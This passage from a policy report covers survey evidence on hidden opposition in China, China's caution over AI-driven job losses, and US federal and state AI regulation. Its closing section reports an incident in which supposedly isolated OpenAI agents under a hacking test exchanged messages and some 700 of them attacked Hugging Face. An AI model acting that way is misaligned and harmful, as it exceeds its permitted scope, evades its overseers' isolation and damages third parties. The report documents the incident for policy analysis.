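or about 8 percentage points either way. A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points here. List experiments are therefore good at detecting widespread concealment and bad at measuring small amounts of it.

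The method can also fail to hide a person's answer. Someone in the second group who answers "none" reveals that she does not trust the government, so the harmless statements should include some that nearly everyone agrees with. People may also count less carefully when a list is longer. If the fourth statement made people miss an average of 0.1 true items, real trust of 72 per cent would look like 62 per cent, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to fear. They can reduce this error by giving the first group a fourth statement that is false for everybody, which makes the two lists equally long.

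Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Chinese Communist Party in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). Support exceeded 90 per cent when they asked people directly, as it had in many earlier surveys, but was between 50 and 70 per cent in the list experiments. They regard even this as an upper limit, because some people may not have trusted the method to protect them. The results also suggested that fear of repression kept about 40 per cent of people from joining protests against the regime.

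If these estimates are roughly right, most Chinese people may still support the party, but a large minority conceal their opposition. The government can probably rely on that minority to obey while it can watch and punish them, but it can rely less on their patience or their help in reporting problems.

### What Chinese optimism about AI means

In the Melbourne survey, 69 per cent of people in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* against taking this acceptance at face value. The Chinese government has censored articles warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. It also deleted posts and suspended the account of Lao Dongyan, a law professor who criticised plans for a national cyber identification system.

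Subtracting the 20 to 40 points of hidden opposition to the party from the 69 per cent would be a mistake, though, because saying that AI is risky is less dangerous than saying that one opposes the party, so fewer people have a reason to lie. Wang herself notes that worries about scams and lost jobs appear in Chinese public discussion. In the Melbourne survey, 67 per cent of Chinese respondents expressed moderate or high concern about AI's risks. This was the lowest share of any country, but people who were afraid to criticise the technology would be unlikely to have given that answer.

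The gap between China and the United States is 34 points, so at least 34 per cent of Chinese respondents would have to be feigning optimism for Americans to be more optimistic. That share is near the top of the range for feigned answers to the much more sensitive question about the party. Chinese optimism also seems less unusual when compared with other emerging economies. In Nigeria and India, which both hold competitive elections, 74 and 55 per cent of respondents respectively said benefits outweighed risks. China is probably more optimistic about AI than the United States, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

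The high confidence that people in China report in their government's own use of AI is harder to accept, because criticising the government is sensitive there. China was one of six countries where 65 to 90 per cent of people expressed at least moderate confidence. Its 69 per cent approval of current safeguards is somewhat easier to accept, though still doubtful, because a complaint about the rules is also a mild criticism of the people who made them. A list experiment on either question would be more useful than another direct poll.

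Even a perfect list experiment would answer only part of Wang's objection. It helps people express criticisms they are afraid to state openly, but censorship also stops criticisms from reaching people. Someone who has never read about a failure of facial recognition may sincerely trust it, but her answer would be weak evidence of how she would react if she learned of one. Wang also points out that China has few independent unions, lawyers or campaign groups to turn private worries into public pressure. Quiet acceptance may help the government introduce AI quickly while depriving it of the complaints that would reveal what was going wrong.

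### Stated trust and actual compliance

These surveys recorded what people said about governments, companies and technology. None measured whether anyone obeyed an AI rule, so any conclusion about compliance is an assumption. Sargent and colleagues cite older research that connects trust in institutions with compliance and with the acceptance of new technologies such as genetic engineering, but their own survey did not test the connection.

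The Melbourne survey comes closest to measuring behaviour, because it asked people how often they use AI. People who considered current safeguards adequate used it more. The correlation was 0.45, so views of the safeguards account for about a fifth of the variation in use. But the survey relied on self-reports, and how often people use AI doesn't show whether they would follow rules about it. Familiarity with AI might also lead people to consider the safeguards adequate, rather than the reverse.

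In the 47 countries, 83 per cent of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI where they lived. Awareness was highest in China, at 49 per cent. People cannot consciously comply with a law they have not heard of, however much they trust the government, although trust might affect how they respond once an official explains the law.

People's attitudes can also differ more than their behaviour. In Monrovia, the most and least trusting people differed much more in their support for the Ebola curfew than in whether they said they had obeyed it. If AI rules were similar, a country with half as much trust as its neighbour would have more than half as much compliance, though the difference in compliance could be larger for rules that do little to protect the people who obey them.

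Researchers could study whether trust affects compliance by comparing violations in more and less trusting regions. More directly, they could survey the managers responsible for companies' hiring software shortly before a rule requiring tests of that software takes effect. The managers would be asked whether they trust the regulator and, separately, whether they think it has the right to impose the rule. Researchers could then compare each manager's answers with inspection results a year later. A poll of the general public cannot replace this survey, because most respondents will never have to decide whether to run the test.

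## China: how dependence on jobs and growth shapes AI policy

The Chinese Communist Party does not face competitive elections, so citizens who hide their opposition from pollsters cannot vote the party out either. Its leaders have still been careful about spreading AI, although in principle they could do so as fast as companies could install it and send the police to deal with anyone who objected. Officials reportedly held back a robotaxi service after taxi drivers complained, courts have ruled against employers who replaced staff with AI, and in October 2026 the government called for caution about automating labour-intensive industries. The party's dependence on growth and jobs helps to explain why it is cautious about AI while also hurrying to spread it.

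### Ambitious targets and too few jobs for the young

AI Plus is a programme by China's cabinet, the State Council, to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (State Council, 2025) sets a target "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes these as targets for adoption across key sectors, but the State Council's wording refers to devices and agents. A phone with an AI assistant would presumably count, so China could get some way towards the targets without replacing any workers.

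More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to official data in Infobae's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA para evitar pérdidas* (2026). Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, says China is hurrying to adopt AI because of its shrinking workforce, weak consumer spending and long property slump. If fewer people are working, growth depends more on how much each worker produces.

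Many young people, however, cannot find work. In October 2026, 17.2 per cent of the urban workforce aged 16 to 24, excluding students, were unemployed, according to UDN's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). The rate for people aged 30 to 59 was 3.9 per cent. Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026) notes that August's youth unemployment rate of 18.9 per cent matched the record under the method that China adopted in December 2023. The fall since August is partly seasonal, because many graduates enter the job market every summer and gradually find work in the autumn.

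AI did not create China's youth unemployment problem. An article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, *中国の若年失業率が高止まり*, puts the rate at around 10 per cent in 2018 and 21.3 per cent, under the old method, in June 2023, when generative AI was still new. Over those five years, the number of university graduates rose from 7.5 million to 11.6 million a year. Many wanted jobs in technology, cars or finance, while employers mostly needed people in warehouses, shops and services. AI could make this mismatch worse. Chinese media report that it has begun to affect administrative assistant and junior accountant jobs, which graduates might otherwise take.

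Scanlon thinks unemployment is politically dangerous because the party's legitimacy depends on delivering rising living standards and opportunity. The labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, described stable employment as a core political responsibility, according to Macao News' *China’s youth unemployment rate falls to a five-month low*. In its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), the State Council links jobs to the country's lasting stability and makes avoiding large-scale unemployment its "bottom line".

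China's government needs AI for growth but fears that AI may eliminate jobs. The party's public support depends on both growth and jobs, so it cannot neglect either.

### The robotaxi dispute in Wuhan

In mid-2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. The petition set off an angry debate on social media. Scanlon writes that the authorities then froze approvals for new Apollo Go vehicles, and for the service's expansion to other cities, for several months in the second half of the year.

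Scanlon counts the freeze as a political retreat. The order of events is consistent with that, but it does not show that the drivers caused the freeze, since regulators may also have worried about safety or traffic. An industry representative in Beijing also told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. One person's account is weak evidence, but it describes the same kind of pressure.

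A second suspension followed in spring 2026. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in The Korea Times, says regulators reportedly stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles across the country after a mass failure of robotaxis in Wuhan. He treats this as another sign that China is slowing its adoption of AI. But a malfunction triggered the suspension, and regulators might have done the same even if they weren't concerned about taxi drivers' jobs.

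Taxi drivers are also unusually well placed to win concessions. They work in the same streets, know one another, share an obvious rival and can take their complaint to the city that licenses them. By contrast, a graduate who gets no interviews because accountancy firms have stopped hiring juniors may never learn that AI was the reason, and has no colleagues to petition with.

Even the drivers benefited only briefly from the freeze. It kept some competitors off the road for a few months, but it did not give the drivers savings, a pension or another trade.

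### Court rulings on dismissal

In the second episode, a Beijing company dismissed an employee after replacing him with an automated system. According to Scanlon, a court ruled in 2025 that replacement by AI was not a valid ground for dismissal, and that the company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or move him to another job. Beijing's labour bureau later published the decision as a "model case" to show how similar disputes should be resolved.

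Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier rulings as American courts do, and a city labour bureau cannot bind a court, so Scanlon goes too far in likening a model case to binding precedent in the United States. Publishing a model case does warn employers what to expect if they dismiss someone on the same grounds. Frey reports that another Chinese court ruled in late April 2026 that an AI firm could not dismiss an employee simply because it had automated his role.

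These rulings help people who already have a permanent job. An employer can avoid the problem by hiring fewer permanent staff, and some were doing so before the rulings. In *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, Liu, Zhang and Tian studied Chinese online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024. The share of a firm's recruitment that went to flexible workers, outside ordinary full-time employment, rose by 1.13 percentage points for each increase of one standard deviation in the firm's exposure to AI.

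Firms exposed to AI advertised fewer full-time jobs for people with less education and experience, and more flexible work for people with similar backgrounds. The proposed explanation is that AI makes some tasks simpler and more standardised, so a cheaper flexible worker can do them with its help. The change is small, but if dismissing permanent staff becomes harder, employers will have another reason to prefer flexible workers. Much of the harm from protecting older employees would then fall on young people looking for their first job.

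Strong job protection is expensive even when it works. Frey gives the example of SAP, a German software company that set aside 2.2 billion euros for voluntary buyouts and early retirement when it cut about 8,000 positions in 2024, or roughly 275,000 euros per position. A large, profitable firm can afford this, but a small one might delay using AI, or lay workers off and risk being sued.

### The government's plans for AI and employment

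In January 2026 the labour ministry promised an official document on AI and jobs (People's Daily Online, *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs*, 2026). Other plans came first, starting in June with the State Council's five-year employment plan, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as a response to an ageing population, weak youth hiring and the rapid advance of AI. In July the labour ministry and three other government bodies called for a system to assess AI's effect on employment, according to etnet's *內地擬五年內分三階段推進「人工智能+人社」應用發展* (2026). The same document set a target of about 50 uses of AI in the ministry's own field by 2027, so the officials responsible for protecting workers from automation are also adopting AI.

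The General Office of the State Council published the main guidelines on 23 October, with 18 measures that Rai (2026) sets out in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* Under the guidelines, companies that introduce AI on a large scale should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected employees and help them retrain or find other work. Officials should assess the risk to jobs before AI projects go ahead in fields where companies need permission to operate. They should also favour AI for dangerous work and for jobs that employers cannot fill, and control how widely and how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries.

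The Chinese text of the guidelines, which ITHome quotes in *国务院办公厅：积极增强人工智能创造就业机会等正面效应*, only "encourages" companies to explore a buffer period. Infobae reports that the guidelines contain no general obligations or deadlines for companies, so a company that dismissed staff without warning would not necessarily have broken a new rule. Gong Piming, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research, warned that labour law was changing more slowly than the technology and left gaps in workers' protection.

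An official request can influence a company even if there is no legal penalty for refusing. A robotaxi company that needs permits from dozens of cities has good reason to avoid annoying the government. But a small accountancy firm that buys an AI subscription needs no such permits, and officials may never notice that it has stopped recruiting.

The guidelines do at least require officials to consider jobs from the start. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, said they replaced an approach in which technology went first and the labour market adapted afterwards, according to El Balad's *قواعد جديدة تهدف إلى جعل نمو الذكاء الاصطناعي داعما لفرص العمل*. Stricter measures may follow. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Lianhe Zaobao, in *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, that he would not rule out government guidance on layoffs.

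### Why local officials answer complaints

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested whether fear of protest makes Chinese officials more responsive. They sent online requests to 2,103 county governments. The writer of each request had failed to find steady work and asked how to get welfare payments.

Each county received one of four versions of the request, chosen at random. The first contained only the request. The second added that people with the same problem might take collective action, the third that the writer might complain to a higher level of government, and the fourth that he was a loyal, long-standing member of the party.

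About a third of the counties replied to the basic request. Both threats made a reply considerably more likely, but professing party loyalty did not. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the threats almost certainly caused the difference.

The result supports the idea that officials respond to the risk of unrest, but they seem to fear their superiors as well as protesters. A county official whose residents protest may lose a promotion, even if the protest poses no danger to the party. Officials can also reply to a complaint without solving the problem, since telling an unemployed man which office to visit is far easier than restricting a robotaxi company or paying him a pension.

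Scanlon cites other field experiments in which local governments answered 36 per cent of queries in China and 22 per cent in the United States. This does not show that Chinese officials serve the public better, because an American whose city ignores her can turn to a journalist, a lawyer or an opposition candidate, while a Chinese petitioner has fewer alternatives.

If officials handle AI the same way, the workers most likely to get help are those who can credibly threaten to gather outside a government building, even though other workers may need it as much or more.

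### Caution as a sign of capacity

Scanlon concludes that fear of unrest may slow the spread of AI in China, and that the political system may tolerate less disruptive change than many in Washington assume. If so, the party's need for public support would constrain it in some of the ways that elections constrain governments elsewhere.

This could be good for workers, because a government that can freeze permits, publicise a court ruling and get several ministries to work on one plan has real means of protecting them. Slowing adoption can also be a sensible policy in its own right. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that new technology destroys jobs quickly but creates new industries only after a delay. He argued that officials cannot predict what those industries will be, so the most they can do now is slow the losses.

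There is limited evidence that concern about jobs has slowed AI adoption in China. The known cases involve vehicles on public roads and a few employees who went to court, while hundreds of millions of people have started using generative AI. The AI Plus targets are still in place, and the October guidelines promote new AI businesses as well as caution. Nobody has estimated how much faster companies would have adopted AI if the government had not worried about jobs. Scanlon leaves open whether the tension between protecting jobs and adopting AI will eventually slow adoption.

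### Caution for want of a safety net

Frey argues that a weak safety net lies behind the same restraint. China's public social spending is only around 10 per cent of national income, less than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its unemployment insurance was designed for people who lose work in a downturn and can expect to find similar work afterwards, and only a fairly small share of the unemployed receive it. Hundreds of millions of rural migrants are at a further disadvantage because the household registration system, *hukou*, ties many public services to a person's place of origin.

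Frey thinks China slows AI because displaced workers can't count on a decent income while they retrain. A taxi driver who has that support has less reason to fight robotaxis than one who would have to live on his savings. Without it, the government has to choose between restricting the technology and suppressing the drivers' opposition.

He supports this with the history of English poor relief. From 1601, parishes were legally required to help the poor, and most gave cash to people who were out of work or badly paid. Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun found that, as England industrialised, counties that spent more per person on poor relief had fewer riots. But the Captain Swing riots broke out in 1830 under the same Poor Law, so relief can at most have reduced unrest.

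Repression can also make it easier to introduce machines. South Korea and Taiwan suppressed independent unions while they industrialised, but they also delivered factory jobs and higher living standards. Frey doubts that China can offer its workers such a bargain now that growth is slower and many young people are shut out of the property market.

Some influential Chinese economists share part of his diagnosis. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai calls for better social welfare and changes to household registration. In February 2026 he went further and suggested that China might explore a universal basic income. The government's steps are more modest. Its targets for 2026 to 2030 include finding new jobs for 25 million unemployed people in cities, according to 24 Chasa's *Безработицата в китайските градове спадна до 5,1% през октомври* (2026). The October guidelines propose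 better social security for flexible workers. Reaching the OECD average in social spending would take more than 10 per cent of national income every year, and no plan comes close to that amount.

Censorship could make a thin safety net more dangerous, because officials who delete pessimistic posts lose an early warning of discontent. After youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for five months and then excluded students from it. In September 2025 the internet regulator announced limits on content that dwells on negative feelings. Observers thought the limits were aimed at young people who post that hard work is pointless, according to the article on Nippon.com.

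The argument that trouble is being hidden has limits, however. There are reasonable grounds for leaving students out of an unemployment rate, and the bureau kept publishing the new rate even when it hit its record in August 2025 and again a year later. The Wuhan drivers also made themselves heard, partly through social media, so censorship evidently does not suppress every complaint. It probably silences scattered people with a vague sense of hopelessness more effectively than it silences an organised trade with a specific demand.

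The two accounts are partly compatible. China may be able to stop a company from replacing its workers and still be bad at supporting people who lose their jobs anyway. It would then cope well with a slow change in a few visible industries, but much worse with a fast one across thousands of offices.

### What to look for in the next few years

The most useful evidence will come from people who have already lost their jobs. If China has a strong capacity to protect workers, more unemployed people should receive benefits over the next few years, and the payments should replace enough of their wages to live on. If the government is using caution to make up for a weak safety net, it will keep restricting particular uses of AI while the benefits hardly change.

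The State Council told local governments to apply the October guidelines according to local conditions, as Global Times reported in *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). Some cities will probably persuade many employers to adopt a buffer period, and others will do little. Researchers could use this variation to test whether the buffer helps displaced workers, by following workers in both groups of cities for a year and comparing how many found work and at what pay. If the buffer only delayed redundancies, the two groups would have similar employment and pay.

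Knowing which workers get protection would also help show whether officials fear unrest or are committed to workers more generally. Officials who fear unrest would probably restrict AI mainly where workers can organise, such as in taxis and food delivery, while those with a more general commitment would also protect office staff who lose their jobs one at a time. The timing of official action matters too, because a government with good information would probably act on job losses before anyone protests.

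The government has promised a special survey of AI's effect on employment, according to ITHome. The fear that trouble stays hidden will look less justified if the government publishes bad results in full, and more justified if it suspends unemployment figures again.

### Control over advanced AI

The Wuhan freeze is the closest case in this record to an order halting an AI company, but it was relatively easy to enforce. Robotaxis need permits and drive on public streets, where anyone can count them, whereas companies train advanced models out of sight in data centres. The courts dealt with employment contracts and had no reason to examine whether the AI was safe.

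China's AI safety rules include compulsory safety assessments, registration of algorithms and ethical reviews. A commentary in Caixin Global judges them effective against malicious use and technical failures but less developed for disruption to employment. China's record on jobs could therefore be poor even if its safety rules worked well, or the other way round.

Fear of unrest does little to strengthen those rules, because the developers of the most advanced models employ few people and the public is unlikely to petition a city government about a training run. The party's reliance on growth may even make officials reluctant to stop those developers. Officials might still stop them if they thought a model threatened the state itself, though not necessarily sooner than other governments would.

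The planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life of a system, Lianhe Zaobao reports. If the law lets inspectors examine a model before release and order its developer to stop, it will matter more for controlling AI than anything the government has done about jobs.

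## The United States: wide demand for regulation and limited federal law

About two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but at the end of November 2026 the United States had no federal law that let inspectors examine a new AI model before release or order its developer to stop. The federal government mostly asked companies to cooperate, and some states required a little more of them. The public had its most direct effect on data centres, which need land, electricity and permission from officials whom local people can vote out.

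### Voluntary testing and a voluntary accord

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event and signed a narrower order on 2 June without a ceremony. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets companies choose whether to take part.

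The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, sets a classified benchmark for how well a model can attack computer systems. If a model is capable enough, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, so the NSA would not designate a model for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

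The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considers this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Officials who have run the benchmark for a year would be better prepared to enforce a mandatory rule if Congress ever passed one. But PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, points out that the scheme resembles a compulsory one from the Biden administration. Trump revoked that scheme on his first day back in office, and 17 months later his administration asked for similar cooperation on a voluntary basis.

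On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

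Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company's auditor reports to that company's own board. This could make the companies more careful, but it doesn't help the state find out whether they are. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to hand over documents and can take them to court. On 30 September an official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC could punish a company for lying to customers about its safety tests, but it has no general authority to decide whether a model is safe enough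 to train.

### The administration's case for restraint

The administration presents its restraint as a deliberate policy. The June order attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to stifle it with burdensome rules. Trump gave a similar reason for cancelling the May signing, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that, according to Fortune (2026). The order also treats speed as a way to improve security. Advanced models can find weaknesses in software before criminals do, so the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access.

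ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that after signing the accord, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood the need for it. Three days after the election in which his party lost both houses of Congress, he still wrote that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches that the technology brings.

Delaying a release could leave a hospital open to an attack that the release would have helped it prevent. But a compulsory 30-day review would delay a cooperative company no longer than the voluntary scheme does, so it would only make a difference to a company that refused to cooperate. Self-policing is harder to defend after a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test that OpenAI was running.

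### Congress before and after the election

Congress met only briefly in September before its members went home to campaign. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in that time was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Congress also had more ambitious bills before it, including the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with Democrat Lori Trahan. The act would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models for safety.

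On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 1 December they had at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach a final vote. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

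The new House majority can investigate without the president's signature. From January, its committee chairs can summon executives and officials and demand their records. House Democrats had already asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, but as the minority they could not compel them to do so. Committees can use subpoenas to find out what went wrong in a training run months earlier, but not to stop the next run.

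The prospects for a federal law are mixed. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by members of both parties. But Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, taxation and who should pay when AI causes harm. The National Law Review considers legislation on children's online safety and chip export controls the most likely to pass, but neither would authorize inspections of AI laboratories.

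### What the states can compel

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company with billions in revenue, so the threat of public embarrassment will probably do more than the fines to make developers comply. The act gives the state information about advanced models but no power to license them.

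California already has a law of this kind. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain critical incidents. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, offered developers some protection against lawsuits if they chose to have a state-approved private body certify their models.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit what states can do. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), xAI and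 the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. Colorado had already postponed the original act once, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change. Overall, the federal government seems to have had more success removing AI rules in 2026 than making them.

Congress could override state AI laws or let the stronger ones stand. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of New York's law. It could also restrict Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 where they impose such duties. Trahan's version would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does.

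### Data centres

Data centres are a visible part of AI that residents can object to at planning meetings. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry on all but one, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Another tracker counted 33 restrictions passed or ahead, with about a dozen still undecided.

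The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, so their number is a poor guide to how many projects they will stop. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion worth. Those figures predate the backlash of 2026, for which the totals will be higher. They are also hard to interpret, because a blocked company may build in the next county and a delay may last a month or several years.

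Texas tried to restrict data centres statewide. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, but after public opinion turned he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that an automatic system was still issuing some permits, and the state had to shut it down. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She won, and her decision will matter well beyond the state because Texas is due to host about a quarter of the data centre capacity the United States will add by 2030.

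Local governments have gained some capacity. Small towns refused some of the richest companies in the world, and they could do so because their voters backed them, even though Mann thought capitalist democracies were feeble in relation to dominant groups. Texas showed less capacity, since at first the state could not carry out its governor's decision. The federal government wants the buildings but has lost some of its ability to get them built.

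Refusing a data center does little to help officials control advanced AI. It may slow the growth of computing power, but officials learn nothing about the models from it. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. If some went abroad, American officials would have less chance to inspect them. The benefit for people facing disruption is clearer when a refusal keeps their electricity bills down, though the town also gives up tax revenue it could have spent on retraining.

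### Why opinion produced so little federal law

Voters may have cared more about other issues, since few put AI among their main priorities in October. An NBC exit poll seems to contradict this, as 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters could call several issues major, and the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. A Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres among Wisconsin voters, but they ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

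Congress acted much as one would expect from this explanation. On 9 November, with Republicans still in control, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with protections for households against the energy costs of data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). No bill on the safety of frontier models had got that far. The bill also changes federal permitting, so some senators may have supported it for other reasons.

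The election results fit poorly with the popular explanation that industry spending has kept federal law limited. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by technology investors, spent at least 54 million dollars on candidates who might favour light regulation. Public First, partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than 63 million dollars on the other side, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 races and Public First won 10 of 17, but the comparison means little because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. The industry did badly in competitive races. Crypto and AI funds had taken a side in twelve that had a result by the next morning, and their side lost nine, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

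The money may have worked earlier, by frightening legislators out of writing bills like the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote that act, in a congressional primary, and he lost even though Public First spent 15 million dollars to support him. Personal access may have mattered more than advertising. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump decided to delay the May order after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. This is the closest the evidence comes to connecting industry influence with a particular rule that the government dropped.

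Trump cited rivalry with China as his reason for the same decision. That concern probably had some influence on him, but his administration did not act on it consistently. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May, ten days before the cancelled signing, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Rivalry can also lead to more regulation. Leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill, and those controls would restrict one of America's most valuable companies.

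Divided government cannot explain what happened before the election, because Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress throughout 2026. They would have needed some Democratic votes in the Senate to pass a safety law, but Democrats were generally more eager for such a law than Republicans were. Divided government becomes a much better explanation from January 2027.

Limited expertise played some part. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, writes that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on as new models appeared. In the executive branch, the former US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice, and changes in its leadership and staff make its capacity uncertain, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA has lost staff and money. But the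 government still has some expertise, since the NSA was evidently thought able to set a classified benchmark within 60 days.

Agencies also lack legal authority, but this is largely the same problem as the lack of federal law. No agency can halt a training run, for example, because Congress has not given any agency that power. Under existing law, the executive had still found a way to require at least some cooperation, through the compulsory scheme that Trump revoked. The United States therefore looks more like Fukuyama's state that has chosen a limited role than like one that cannot act. The staff cuts could leave it unable to act, since a future president who wanted to enforce a strict law would first have to rehire people.

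The president's opposition is the simplest explanation for why federal law remained limited in 2026, and it fits the record best. The companies' access to him reinforced that opposition, and his party risked little politically by going along because voters had other worries. Public distrust of the government played little part. It may matter more if Congress passes a law and a regulator has to ask people to be patient while it suspends a product they use.

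### Who could give orders after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

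OpenAI made most of the important decisions that followed. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which the company lifted on 28 August.

| Step | Who could decide on it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and testimony | The FTC, prosecutors, congressional committees |
| Prosecute the unauthorised access | The Justice Department, if it could prove intent |
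| Contain the agents | OpenAI |
| Let outside researchers investigate | OpenAI |
| Pause training, and restart it | OpenAI |
| Shelve the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |

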